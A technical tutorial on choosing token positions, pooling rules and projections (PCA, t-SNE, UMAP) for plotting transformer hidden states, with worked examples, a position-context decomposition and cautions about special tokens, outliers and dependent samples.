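# Choosing token positions and pooling for plots of transformer hidden states

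## What is plotted: hidden states, token positions and projections

A transformer language model processes text as tokens, which are words or word fragments produced by a tokenizer. The model represents each token as a vector, often several thousand numbers long, and each layer changes that vector slightly. A token's hidden state at a given layer is its vector after that layer. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, describe it as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to and including that layer. Researchers plot hidden states to see how a model arranges its inputs, for instance whether true statements lie apart from false ones. To make a plot, they have to choose which vectors to show as points and how to reduce thousands of coordinates to two.

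### From a text to a dot

If we run 200 short messages to a shop (100 complaints and 100 notes of thanks) through a Llama model whose hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, and save the output of one layer, we get a table for each message with one row per token and 4,096 columns. A 12-token message gives 12 rows, and a 31-token message gives 31. A text of $T$ tokens gives rows $h_1, \dots, h_T$, each a vector in $\mathbb{R}^d$, with $d = 4096$ here.

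Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, built a pipeline of this kind for GPT-2 and LLaMa. It runs texts through the model, saves each hidden state with labels for its sample, position and layer, and projects a chosen subset to two dimensions. Their 64 book passages of 2,048 tokens each produced 131,072 vectors at each point in LLaMa where they recorded hidden states.

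The layer is a separate choice, and comparing token rules makes sense only if the layer stays the same. Sadeghi and Becker read Llama-3.1-8B at layer 14 of 32, and this report uses that layer from here on. Some evidence suggests that the choice of layer matters little. In *PoolBench*, Agarwal (2026) scored 19 ways of combining token vectors on 17 concepts in three causal models, and the scores kept almost the same order from one candidate layer to another (rank correlations of 0.961 to 0.990). However, differences between easy and hard concepts probably account for much of that agreement, and the scores measure classification, not how a plot looks.

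A plot with a dot for every token can use all the rows as they stand. This is a per-token cloud, and the 200 messages might fill it with 4,000 dots. A plot with one dot per message needs something more, because a table of 12 rows and a table of 31 rows are not points in the same space. Some rule has to turn each table into a single vector $\phi$ of 4,096 numbers. The common rules are short:

| Rule | Formula | Dots per text |
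|---|---|---|
| All tokens | keep $h_1, \dots, h_T$ | $T$ |
| First token | $\phi = h_1$ | 1 |
| Last token | $\phi = h_T$ | 1 |
| Mean pooling | $\phi = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} h_i$ | 1 |
| Max pooling | $\phi_j = \max_i h_{ij}$ for each coordinate $j$ | 1 |

Most of Agarwal's other rules are variations on the mean, taken over the last 4, 8 or 16 tokens, over content words only, or over four chunk averages. Sentence Transformers, a Python library that turns texts into vectors, offers six pooling modes, with the mean as the default, according to its *Modules* documentation. Agarwal notes that published work on steering (pushing a model's hidden states in a chosen direction) usually uses the final token or the mean without testing alternatives.

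Different rules can place the same text at very different points. Suppose a text has four tokens whose hidden states have only two coordinates each: (9, 0), (1, 2), (0, 4) and (2, 2). The first-token rule places the text at (9, 0) and the last-token rule at (2, 2). Mean pooling places it at (3, 2) and max pooling at (9, 4), and no token in the text lies at either point. The single 9 also shifts the mean a lot. Without the first token, the mean would be (1, 2.67).

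So each of the 200 messages yields four different dots at a single layer. If the plot shows two clusters, they may be complaints and thanks. But if most complaints end in a question mark and most thanks in an exclamation mark, the last-token dots could split on punctuation alone, and the mean-pooled dots might not split at all. A cluster may therefore reflect either the texts or the rule used to make the points.

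### Which tokens each position can draw on

The answer depends partly on what a row of the table can contain, and the attention mask decides that. Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. At position $i$ the layer adds a weighted sum of vectors computed at the positions $j$, with weights $a_{ij}$ that are never negative and add up to one. In a causal model (GPT, Llama, Qwen) the mask sets $a_{ij} = 0$ whenever $j > i$, so nothing flows backwards from later tokens. A bidirectional model (BERT, RoBERTa) has no such restriction. For the sentence "The bank was steep", with one token per word and no special tokens, this gives:

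| Position | Token | Causal model draws on | Bidirectional model draws on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | The | The, bank, was, steep |
| 2 | bank | The, bank | The, bank, was, steep |
| 3 | was | The, bank, was | The, bank, was, steep |
| 4 | steep | The, bank, was, steep | The, bank, was, steep |

The sentences "The bank was closed" and "The bank was muddy" differ only in their last word, which suggests a lender in the first and a river in the second. In a causal model, the hidden state at "bank" is the same in both sentences at every layer, because the text up to that point is identical. The hidden states can differ only from the fourth token onward. In a bidirectional model, they can already differ at "bank".

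Adding layers to a causal model does not let a token draw on later tokens. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) treats the combined flow through all layers as one matrix of mixing weights, and the entries above the diagonal, which would hold the weights from later tokens, are still all zero. Rastogi (2026), in *Small Heads, Strong Decisions*, explains that only the last token therefore draws on the whole input, so mean pooling mixes in tokens that each draw on only a prefix. Row 1 of a causal table holds information about one token, while row $T$ can hold information about all of them, so the rows are not interchangeable samples of the text. The rows of a bidirectional table are more alike in this respect, though each still belongs to its own token.

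A model's name does not always indicate which mask it uses. Many developers of embedding models (models that output one vector per text) start from a causal model and remove the mask, according to *Causal2Vec* (2025). Rastogi also describes a family of classifiers, Decision 3.0, that uses bidirectional attention in some layers and causal attention in the rest.

### Tokens that nobody typed

The table usually has rows for tokens that are not in the message. Many causal models place a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before every text. Ning and colleagues added one to each LLaMa input because LLaMa's training inputs all began with one. When there is a BOS token, $h_1$ is its hidden state. Nothing precedes the token, so a causal model produces exactly the same $h_1$ for all 200 messages. This vector usually has a far larger norm than the others.

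BERT puts a CLS token at the start of its input and a SEP token at the end, with another SEP between the two texts if the input is a pair. RoBERTa has equivalent tokens with other names. The CLS token draws on the whole text, and Agarwal describes it as the established default for representing a passage in BERT-style models. The formula $\phi = h_1$ therefore gives a constant in Llama but a candidate summary of the text in BERT, so readers who see "first token" in a caption need to know which model the hidden states came from.

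Chat formats place fixed markers, called template tokens, around a user's message. In Rastogi's full example, markers open and close each turn, and a role name labels it. A system instruction comes before the user's text, which is followed by an assistant turn with an empty thinking block and a few prefilled words ending in a colon. In such a prompt, $h_T$ is always the hidden state at that final colon. Its coordinates still vary between prompts because they depend on all the preceding tokens, but no point in a last-token plot would represent a word the user wrote. A mean over the whole prompt would include the system instruction. Sentence Transformers has an option to exclude prompt tokens from pooling. Sadeghi and Becker avoided template tokens by feeding raw text even to chat-tuned models, so their last token is the last token of the review or answer.

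Special tokens and padding can easily cause errors here. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* warns that chat templates should already contain the special tokens they need, so a tokenizer that adds its own afterwards can duplicate them. Every text may then start with two BOS tokens, which shifts each later position by one. Padding tokens are filler that brings short texts up to a common length. If a program includes them when averaging hidden states, the averages for short texts will move closer together only because the texts are short.

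### What PCA, t-SNE and UMAP preserve

PCA, principal component analysis, is a linear projection onto the directions along which the points vary most. For points $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with mean $\bar{x}$, the first axis is the unit vector $u$ that maximises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left(u^\top (x_n - \bar{x})\right)^2,$$

and the second maximises the same quantity among directions perpendicular to the first. Dots that lie apart in a PCA plot are at least that far apart in the full space, since a projection of this kind can only shorten distances. The converse fails: dots on top of each other may differ a great deal along the third axis or the thirtieth.

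The square in the formula makes PCA sensitive to outliers. Suppose 199 points have variance 1 in every direction and one more point lies 100 units from their centre. That point adds about $100^2/200 = 50$ to the variance along its own direction, so the first axis will point towards it and the other 199 points will be crowded into a small part of the plot. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows a group of distant outliers dominating the PCA plot of two artificial clusters. Ning and colleagues had the same problem with hidden states, where a few very long vectors hid the structure among the rest. They often dropped the initial position or rescaled every vector to length one, which keeps its direction but discards its length. They also ran PCA without subtracting the mean, to keep the origin in place. The first axis may then mainly show the direction from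 the origin to the average vector, so their plots are not directly comparable with ordinary PCA plots.

A PCA plot of text can also be uninformative because the first two axes capture little of the variance. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) projected 485,900 paragraphs of the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by a vector of 768 numbers from a language model. The first two PCA axes captured 6.6% of the variance, and the plot was a fuzzy cloud. t-SNE and UMAP plots of the same vectors showed clusters that matched topics such as video games and mathematics.

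Those two methods are nonlinear and aim to keep near neighbours near. t-SNE first converts distances into neighbour weights,

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\|x_i - x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\left(-\|x_i - x_k\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)},$$

with a separate width $\sigma_i$ for each point, set so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours (the user's "perplexity" setting). It then shifts the dots about on the page until their own neighbour weights match these as closely as it can manage. Distances enter only through this ratio, and that has an odd consequence. Add the same constant $C$ to every squared distance: the factor $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$ appears above and below the line and cancels. With a large $C$ all the distances become nearly equal and the groups are barely distinct any more, yet the t-SNE plot does not change. Bergam and colleagues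 built such an impostor for a real data set of 2,638 cells, and its plot is hard to tell from the original's.

Unlike PCA, t-SNE can hide outliers. Bergam and colleagues represented 2,225 BBC news articles with RoBERTa vectors and found that they could add 1,100 far outliers without damaging the topic clusters in the t-SNE plot. The outliers joined the existing structure, so a tidy t-SNE plot does not show that the data are free of extreme vectors. Adding only 220 points designed to be close neighbours of many articles at once did far more harm, and could reduce the separation of topics in the plot by half.

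UMAP belongs to the same family but pulls neighbours together more strongly, which is why its clusters are more compact, according to de Bodt and colleagues. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, list its usual faults: it does not preserve global structure, and it draws unevenly dense data as roughly even. The user can choose the distance measure. Ning and colleagues used cosine distance, which ignores vector length, so very long vectors cannot dominate as they do with straight-line distance.

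The islands still reflect real groups in the data, in this case the Wikipedia topics. Earlier proofs, which Bergam and colleagues review, establish that t-SNE draws separate clusters when the data contain well-separated round ones. But the plot does not show how strong the separation is, and De Bodt and colleagues say that distances between clusters in these plots do not indicate distances in the full space. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that people commonly interpret these distances anyway in published analyses.

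### Silhouette score and AUROC

Because the eye is easy to fool, a plot is better with a number beside it. The silhouette score measures how well given groups separate. For point $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other members of its own group and $b(i)$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Then

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i), b(i)\}},$$

and the score for the whole set is the average over all points. A complaint at average distance 2 from other complaints and 5 from the thanks scores 0.6. Swap the distances and it scores −0.6. Values near zero mean that the groups hardly separate.

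A silhouette score depends heavily on which vectors are used to compute it. Bergam and colleagues proved that two equal groups can have any silhouette score between 0 and 1 in the full space, even one very close to 0, and still produce a t-SNE map on which they score a perfect 1. A score computed from the plotted points may therefore reflect the projection more than the data. The useful score is the one computed from the original 4,096-coordinate vectors, though even that depends on the pooling rule that produced them.

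AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. With 100 complaints and 100 thanks there are 10,000 such pairs, so a classifier that ranks 8,000 of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.8. Guessing gives 0.5. The classifier in this literature is usually linear, which means it scores a text by $w^\top \phi$ for some fixed direction $w$. Agarwal and Sadeghi and Becker all score it on texts not used to fit $w$. This precaution is essential with so few texts, because in 4,096 dimensions some direction will perfectly separate almost any labelling of 200 points, including a random one.

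The same points can give a high AUROC and a PCA plot with no visible structure. The classifier needs only one direction along which complaints and thanks differ, but that direction shows up in the first two PCA axes only if it accounts for a large share of the variance.

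## Plotting every token: what a cloud of token vectors shows

Plotting every token loses only the information that the projection to two dimensions drops, but the plot is hard to read. Two dots can be far apart because their tokens differ in position, source text or word, or because one is a special token. These differences overlap in a plot of 4,000 dots, and in a PCA plot the largest one determines the axes.

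### Splitting a hidden state into four parts

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, pull the differences apart by taking averages. Take $C$ texts of $T$ tokens each, at a single layer, and write $h_{c,t}$ for the hidden state at position $t$ of text $c$. Then

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t},$$

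$$\mu = \frac{1}{CT}\sum_{c,t} h_{c,t}, \qquad \text{pos}_t = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} h_{c,t} - \mu, \qquad \text{ctx}_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} h_{c,t} - \mu.$$

The global mean $\mu$ is the average of all the hidden states. The position effect $\text{pos}_t$ is the average hidden state at position $t$ minus $\mu$, and the text effect $\text{ctx}_c$ is the average hidden state of text $c$ minus $\mu$. The remainder $\text{resid}_{c,t}$ is what is left after subtracting these three terms from the hidden state, so the equation holds for any model. Statisticians call this split two-way analysis of variance and use it for data such as crop yields by field and fertiliser.

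The smallest example that shows all the parts has two texts, a complaint and a note of thanks, each with two tokens whose hidden states have a single coordinate.

| Token | Hidden state | Global mean | Position effect | Text effect | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint, token 1 | 1 | 5 | −3 | −2 | 1 |
| Complaint, token 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | −2 | −1 |
| Thanks, token 1 | 3 | 5 | −3 | 2 | −1 |
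| Thanks, token 2 | 11 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The position effects add up to zero, and so do the text effects. The remainders add up to zero within each text and at each position. Because of this the cross terms cancel when we compute a variance, and along any direction $u$

$$\operatorname{Var}(u^\top h) = \operatorname{Var}(u^\top \text{pos}) + \operatorname{Var}(u^\top \text{ctx}) + \operatorname{Var}(u^\top \text{resid}).$$

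In the example the total is 14, with 9 from position, 4 from text and 1 from the remainder. PCA picks the direction in which the total is largest. If position varies most, the first axis will mostly show position, even when the texts differ clearly.

The same equation shows what each rule keeps when all texts have the same length:

| Rule | What the point contains |
|---|---|
| All tokens | $\mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t}$ |
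| First token | $\mu + \text{pos}_1 + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,1}$ |
| Last token | $\mu + \text{pos}_T + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,T}$ |
| Mean pooling | $\mu + \text{ctx}_c$ |
| Max pooling | no such formula |

In a last-token plot, $\mu$ and $\text{pos}_T$ are the same for every text, so they shift all the dots together, and the differences between dots come only from the text effect and the remainder at the final token. Under mean pooling, the differences come only from the text effect. In the example, the two texts lie 4 apart under mean pooling (3 and 7), 6 apart under the last-token rule (5 and 11) and 2 apart under the first-token rule (1 and 3), so the remainder can widen or narrow a gap. When a causal model's input starts with a BOS token, $h_1$ is the same vector in every text, so the remainder there exactly cancels the text effect. Max pooling does not fit this decomposition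 because the largest of several sums need not equal the sum of the largest parts, so position and word effects can affect the result.

When messages differ in length, the mean-pooled point depends partly on length, because the position effects in a message (positions 1 to 12 in a 12-token message, for example) need not average to zero. The last token's vector includes $\text{pos}_{12}$ in a 12-token message and $\text{pos}_{31}$ in a 31-token message.

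Song and Zhong's best-known finding is that text effects form clear clusters by topic. Since $\mu + \text{ctx}_c$ is the mean-pooled vector, these are clusters of mean-pooled points, and a raw token cloud from the same texts may not show them. The clusters also follow documents more directly than topics. In the GPT-2 example, the sequences came from four documents, 32 from each, and the similarities formed four blocks. Pieces of one document share a subject, but also names, style and formatting.

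### How much of the cloud is position

Song and Zhong measured the parts in GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2, using 6,400 samples and windows of 512 tokens. Their averages start at the second position because the first token of each sequence distorted their plots. The table gives averages over layers. "Position" is the relative size of the position part, and the last two columns are cosine similarities between text effects.

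| Model | Text source | Position | Different documents | Same document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenWebText | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| GPT-2 | WikiText | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| BERT | OpenWebText | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| BERT | WikiText | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| BLOOM | OpenWebText | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| BLOOM | WikiText | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Llama 2 | OpenWebText | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
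| Llama 2 | WikiText | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 | GitHub | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.40 |

The position column is a ratio of operator norms, $\|P\|_{\text{op}} / \|M\|_{\text{op}}$, not a share of variance. Here $M$ holds all the hidden states minus $\mu$, and $P$ holds the matching position effects. The operator norm of such a matrix measures spread along its widest direction, which for $M$ is the first PCA axis. The squared ratio is therefore the variance of the position effects along their own widest direction divided by the variance of the whole cloud along its first PCA axis.

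In GPT-2 on OpenWebText, the ratio is about 0.98 in the middle layers. Its square is 0.96, so position alone accounts for nearly all the variance that the first PCA axis can show. A PCA plot from one of these layers therefore mostly shows token position. At the last layer the ratio falls to 0.075, and position almost disappears from the first axis. A token cloud from GPT-2 can thus look very different a few layers later, even though the layer may have mattered little for Agarwal's scores.

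For Llama 2 the same calculation gives about 2% on OpenWebText, which suggests that position matters little there, though outliers may partly explain the low figure. The position effects in many Llama 2 layers lie almost exactly along one line (their "stable rank", total variance divided by variance along the widest direction, is 1.00, against about 1.9 in GPT-2). A few extreme vectors left in the data would produce that pattern, but a smooth curve normally would not. Such vectors would also inflate the denominator of the ratio, so a cloud of ordinary Llama 2 tokens could show a larger position effect than 2%.

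If position obscures other structure in the plot, subtracting $\text{pos}_t$ from every hidden state removes its average effect, provided there are enough texts to estimate that average. Dropping the PCA axes that carry position is cruder and works only if position and text occupy different directions. They nearly do in GPT-2 and BERT, where the average cosine similarities between position effects and text effects are about 0.05 or less. In Llama 2 they are 0.19 to 0.32, above the random baseline of about 0.1 that Song and Zhong give. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) argues that no division into subspaces can fully separate position from word content, because position vectors are not perpendicular to word vectors even at the input. Subtraction does not need that separation, but it does not remove effects that depend on position and word jointly.

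### Position curves

Song and Zhong found that the position effects $\text{pos}_1, \dots, \text{pos}_T$ tend to trace a smooth curve, often a spiral, that stays within roughly 8 to 13 dimensions. The curve persisted even when they fed BLOOM random tokens, so a spiral in a token plot isn't evidence of anything in the texts.

Ning and colleagues plotted such curves for GPT-2 and LLaMa. They averaged the hidden states over all passages and over the intermediate layers before applying PCA, which left one dot per position. Averaging over texts removes the text effects and the remainders, so these plots show position alone and look much cleaner than a raw cloud. They kept six PCA dimensions and plotted all 15 pairs. For GPT-2, a helix appeared in every pair. The pattern for LLaMa was less clear. In the leading dimensions, a long tail of early positions led into a dense cloud of later ones, but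 this shape was absent from the last few pairs.

The difference fits the way the two models encode position. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token before the first layer, so the helix is there from the start. LLaMa uses rotary encoding, which rotates vectors inside the attention step according to their positions and adds nothing directly to the hidden state. Rotation gives attention only the offset between two tokens, but *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) identifies two other ways absolute position enters the hidden states. The first is the causal mask, which limits attention at position $i$ to exactly $i$ tokens. The attention weights over those tokens must sum to one, so the calculation depends on $i$. The second is the hidden state at the first position, which influences later tokens through attention.

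Their evidence concerns attention patterns, so it does not establish what causes LLaMa's tail. Ning and colleagues leave open whether rotary encoding produces it or whether hidden states become more alike as tokens have more preceding text to draw on. If the second explanation is right, a token cloud of short texts, such as 12-token messages, would lie entirely within the tail, where position changes the vectors most.

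### Token types

Factors other than position can also dominate a cloud of token vectors. *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers* (Ferry, Ching and Kawai, 2023) shows an example in a model small enough to inspect fully. Each input is a square board of tokens with a uniform background and one or more objects, which are built from fixed arrangements of object tokens. Some tokens are masked, and the model has to restore them using the whole board, as BERT does with words. The architecture keeps position in a separate set of vectors, which largely removes it from the comparison.

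When Ferry and colleagues applied PCA to all the tokens together, they got separate clusters of masked background, unmasked background, and object tokens at most stages of the computation. The first two axes, which separated background from object and masked from unmasked, explained 38% of the variance on average. The plot doesn't show which object a token belongs to, although the model needs this information to fill in the gaps.

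They then ran PCA again on the unmasked object tokens from 1,000 boards. The output of the last attention step now clustered by object, and the output of the last block clustered by token identity. The objects had been hidden before because differences between token types dominated the PCA axes, and because the clustering by object was clear only at some stages. Yet a linear classifier could identify the object almost perfectly from the first attention step onward, including at stages without visible clusters. A cloud that shows no groups is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

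In some recent language models, token type can split a plot in new ways. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A\*-Thought-V2*, trained Qwen models to replace some written reasoning steps with latent tokens, continuous vectors that each stand for a whole step. In a PCA plot of one response to a competition mathematics problem, the latent tokens formed a compact cluster apart from the text tokens. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that latent tokens encode structured, compressed reasoning. They may be right, but the two types would probably separate anyway, because a latent position receives the previous position's final hidden state as input instead of a word vector, and its training target is a blend of many words. To learn about the reasoning, one would have to plot the latent tokens alone and see whether they group by the kind of step they replace.

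Chat prompts raise the same problem on a smaller scale. A chat format adds the same template tokens to each of the 200 shop messages, and each of these tokens can form a tight cluster of 200 dots. These clusters are real groups in the data, but they don't reflect whether a message is a complaint or a thank-you.

### One word in many sentences

Even without special tokens, a cloud contains many different words. Because each hidden state builds on its word's starting vector, the copies of "the" from 200 messages share something that "refund" lacks. In the decomposition, most of this difference falls into the remainder, which Song and Zhong say contains token-specific information and is too large to ignore. Differences between words make a cloud of complaints and thanks hard to interpret. The colours may overlap because most of the dots are commas, articles and pronouns, which both kinds of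 message contain, and a region of only complaints may just be where the word "refund" lies.

Plotting the same word in many different sentences solves this, because all the dots start from the same word vector and can differ only through context and position. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that does this. The user enters a word, and the tool retrieves 1,000 sentences containing it from the introductions of English Wikipedia articles, runs them through BERT and saves the hidden state at that word from a chosen layer. A UMAP plot of these vectors generally showed a cluster for each sense of the word. The word "die" gave three well-separated clusters, one of which had a gradient related to how many people died.

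Coenen and colleagues also checked the separation in the full space. They averaged the hidden states for each sense in a labelled corpus and assigned each test word to the sense with the nearest average. This gave an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall) of 71.1, compared with 64.8 for always choosing the most common sense. The clusters reflect real information about word senses, but a gain of about six points is much less dramatic than the plots suggest. The choice of words probably explains some of that contrast, since "die" has senses that are easy to tell apart and the test set included many words whose senses are close.

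In another experiment, they took 25,096 pairs of sentences that use the same word in different senses and joined each pair with "and". At the final layer, the share of words closer to the average for the wrong sense rose from 2.43% to 8.23%. Joining a random sentence instead made no difference. A token in BERT seems to pick up meaning from related text nearby, even when that text belongs to a separate statement. If someone plots the word "charge" from long customer emails, a dot's location may partly reflect another "charge" two sentences away.

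The method also works for causal models, but later words cannot affect the target's hidden state. If a plot from Llama does not separate a word's senses clearly, the reason may be only that the words showing which sense is meant came after the target. In GPT-2, the hidden states for "die" as the third word and as the thirtieth will also differ because of position effects, which are large in that model, so it helps to use sentences where the word appears at a similar place or to subtract $\text{pos}_t$ first.

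### The cloud of a single text

Plotting one text at a time removes the differences between texts. The sum $\mu + \text{ctx}_c$ in the decomposition becomes a constant, so the plot shows only the position and remainder terms. It can show how the parts of a text relate to each other, but not how complaints differ from thanks.

VisBERT (van Aken, Winter and colleagues, 2020) is a web tool that draws clouds of this kind for BERT models trained to answer questions about a passage. Each dot is one token, coloured by whether it belongs to the question, the predicted answer, the supporting facts or the rest of the passage. A slider moves through the layers. Van Aken and colleagues describe four phases in all three of their question-answering data sets. In early layers, tokens group by topic, much as in older word vectors that ignore context. In middle layers, names group with their attributes. Later,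 the question tokens move close to the facts that support the answer, and in the last layers the answer tokens separate from everything else.

The last phase is partly a product of training, since these models are trained to mark where the answer begins and ends. An untrained BERT, or one trained for another task, would probably not separate answer tokens from the rest. The tool removes padding and then fits PCA separately for every text and every layer, so the axes have no fixed meaning. A cluster that jumps from left to right as the slider moves from layer 8 to layer 9 may not have moved at all in the full space. Readers can compare only which tokens lie together from one layer to the next.

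It is hard to compare hundreds of such pictures by eye, so newer work replaces each cloud with a number. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, estimate a cloud's intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which points spread around their neighbours. A curved sheet in a space of 4,096 coordinates has intrinsic dimension 2. The estimate relies on how quickly neighbours accumulate. In $d$ dimensions, the number of points within distance $r$ grows like $r^d$, so when $d$ is high the nearest and second-nearest neighbours are almost equally far away. If $r_{i,1}$ and $r_{i,2}$ are these two distances for token $i$, the simplest version of the estimate for $N$ tokens is

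$$\hat{d} = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln\left(r_{i,2}/r_{i,1}\right)}.$$

The formula gives about 10 if the second neighbour is always 10% farther away than the first, and about 40 if it is always 2.5% farther. Viswanathan and colleagues apply the same principle, mainly to the second and fourth neighbours.

They applied it to 2,244 prompts in four causal models, including Llama 3 8B, and cut every prompt to 1,024 tokens so that length could not bias the estimates. The dimension peaked in early to middle layers and was on the order of 10. That is far below the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3 8B's hidden states but well above 2, so any two-dimensional plot of these clouds has to misplace many neighbours.

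In their shuffling experiment, putting a prompt's tokens in random order raised the dimension of its token cloud. But when they built a cloud from one last-token vector per prompt, using 20-token stretches of the same prompts, shuffling lowered the dimension. Last-token clouds also typically have a higher dimension than token clouds, around 40. The two set-ups shuffle different amounts of text, so the comparison is not perfectly clean. Still, with the same model and collection of prompts, shuffling had opposite effects depending on whether each point was a token or a prompt. In t-SNE plots at layer 11, shuffled and unshuffled text formed separate regions in both cases, so the plots alone would not have shown that the dimension changed in opposite directions.

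The dimension does carry information about the prompt. A linear classifier that used only the dimension at each layer of Llama 3 separated malicious from harmless prompts with 90% to 94% accuracy on three data sets. Accuracy fell to between 60% and 89% for prompts of 100 to 200 tokens, and Viswanathan and colleagues consider the estimates reliable only from about 500 tokens. The method is therefore unsuitable for 12-token shop messages, which have too few points to measure a cloud's shape.

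### Why 4,000 dots are not 4,000 observations

Tokens from the same text are dependent because they share a text effect and attention has mixed information between them at every layer. A second token from the same complaint therefore adds much less evidence about complaints in general than a token from a new complaint would. The formula for $\hat{d}$ treats the tokens as independent draws, and so does anyone who computes an average or a silhouette score from a token cloud.

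The decomposition gives a rough idea of how much less. Suppose a share $\rho$ of the variance comes from the text effect and the rest varies independently from token to token. The average of $C$ texts with $T$ tokens each is then only as precise as the average of

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{CT}{1 + (T-1)\rho}$$

independent tokens. For 100 complaints of 20 tokens and $\rho = 0.1$, the 2,000 dots are worth about 690. For Ning and colleagues' 64 LLaMa passages of 2,048 tokens, the same $\rho$ would make 131,072 dots worth about 640. Longer passages add dots quickly and evidence slowly, since $N_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $C/\rho$. The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, and neighbouring tokens resemble each other in ways the formula ignores, so the true figures could well be lower.

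In t-SNE and UMAP plots, the dependence between tokens of the same text can create visible clusters, because many of a token's nearest neighbours may come from that text. A plot of ten long complaints and ten long notes of thanks could show 20 islands, one for each text. Each island would have a single colour however the texts were labelled, so the colours would not be evidence that the vectors separate complaints from thanks. Colouring the dots by text as well as by label reveals the problem. Any test of the separation with a classifier has to keep all tokens of a text in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise the classifier can succeed by recognising the text.

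Texts of unequal length also distort the plot. If 199 messages have 20 tokens each and one has 1,000, the long one supplies a fifth of all the dots. PCA gives every dot the same weight, so a single long complaint can tilt the axes towards its own vocabulary. Song and Zhong, and Viswanathan and colleagues, avoid this by using sequences of one fixed length, but that excludes shorter texts and so would not suit shop messages. Drawing the same number of random tokens from each text, say ten, keeps all but the very shortest messages and gives each one equal weight.

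Randomly subsampling the pooled tokens thins the cloud but leaves long texts as dominant as before. Ning and colleagues fitted one UMAP on 100,000 randomly chosen vectors and used it to plot a different 500,000, because using all of them was not feasible. This is a sensible check that the layout does not depend on particular dots. But both samples came from the same 64 or 128 passages, so it does not test whether the layout would hold for other books. A stricter check would fit on half the texts and plot the other half. A plot with one random token per text has no dependence within texts, but it has far fewer dots.

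Filtering by token type changes the plot more than thinning does. *VL-InterpreT* (Aflalo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) plots word tokens and image patches from a model that processes both, after removing stop words (such as "the" and "of") and background patches before running t-SNE. Users can then look for words that lie near the matching part of an image. The filter is reasonable for that purpose, but the resulting plot covers only content words and foreground objects, and shows little about how the model arranges most of its input.

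Removing tokens before fitting PCA lets the axes capture the differences among the remaining tokens, which is how the object clusters in Ferry and colleagues' boards became visible. Hiding the same tokens after the fit leaves the axes unchanged, so the remaining dots may still form a single clump. A caption for a token cloud should therefore state the number of texts and dots, which tokens the author removed, and whether the author removed them before or after the fit.

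## The first token in causal models: a constant point and an outlier

In a causal model, the first token can attend only to itself, so its hidden state holds almost nothing about the text and is a poor choice for a plot with one dot per text. It also distorts plots that include it with other tokens, because in the middle layers of most causal models its hidden state has a far larger norm than any other, often by a factor of hundreds or thousands. One such vector per text is enough to determine the axes of a per-token plot or move a mean-pooled dot a long way.

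### One vector for every text

If each of the 200 shop messages starts with a BOS token, the vector at position 1 is the same in all of them. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) points out that attention at this position reduces to multiplication by a fixed matrix, because the token can attend only to itself. A plot of these vectors at layer 14, or at any other layer, shows 200 dots on top of each other, and a classifier that uses them can't tell the messages apart.

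A plot of the first token may still look like data, because rounding errors on a graphics processor can depend on how many texts it handles at once, and the plotting program stretches its axes to fit whatever differences it finds. If someone runs the complaints in one batch and the thanks in another, the rounding errors could even separate the two groups. An axis that spans a thousandth of a unit when the vectors are hundreds of units long is a sign of this problem. t-SNE will usually spread the points into a round blob even though there are no real distances between them.

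A causal model also produces constant vectors for every token in an opening that all the texts share. If every chat prompt begins with the same 30 template and system tokens, the first 30 vectors are the same for every text, with or without a BOS token, and the first position that can differ is the start of the user's message. Left-padding shifts these positions in short texts, so row 1 of the table belongs to a padding token and the BOS token comes later.

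### Without a BOS token

Qwen and Pythia models don't use a BOS token, and users can switch it off for Llama. Without it, the vector at position 1 depends only on the text's first token, which is a word or part of one. If 60 of the 100 notes of thanks open with "Thanks", all 60 appear as a single dot, and so does a complaint that begins "Thanks for nothing". The plot can't have more distinct dots than there are distinct first tokens, however many texts it includes. It may still partly separate the groups, because complaints and thanks tend to open differently, but a list of opening words would show the same thing.

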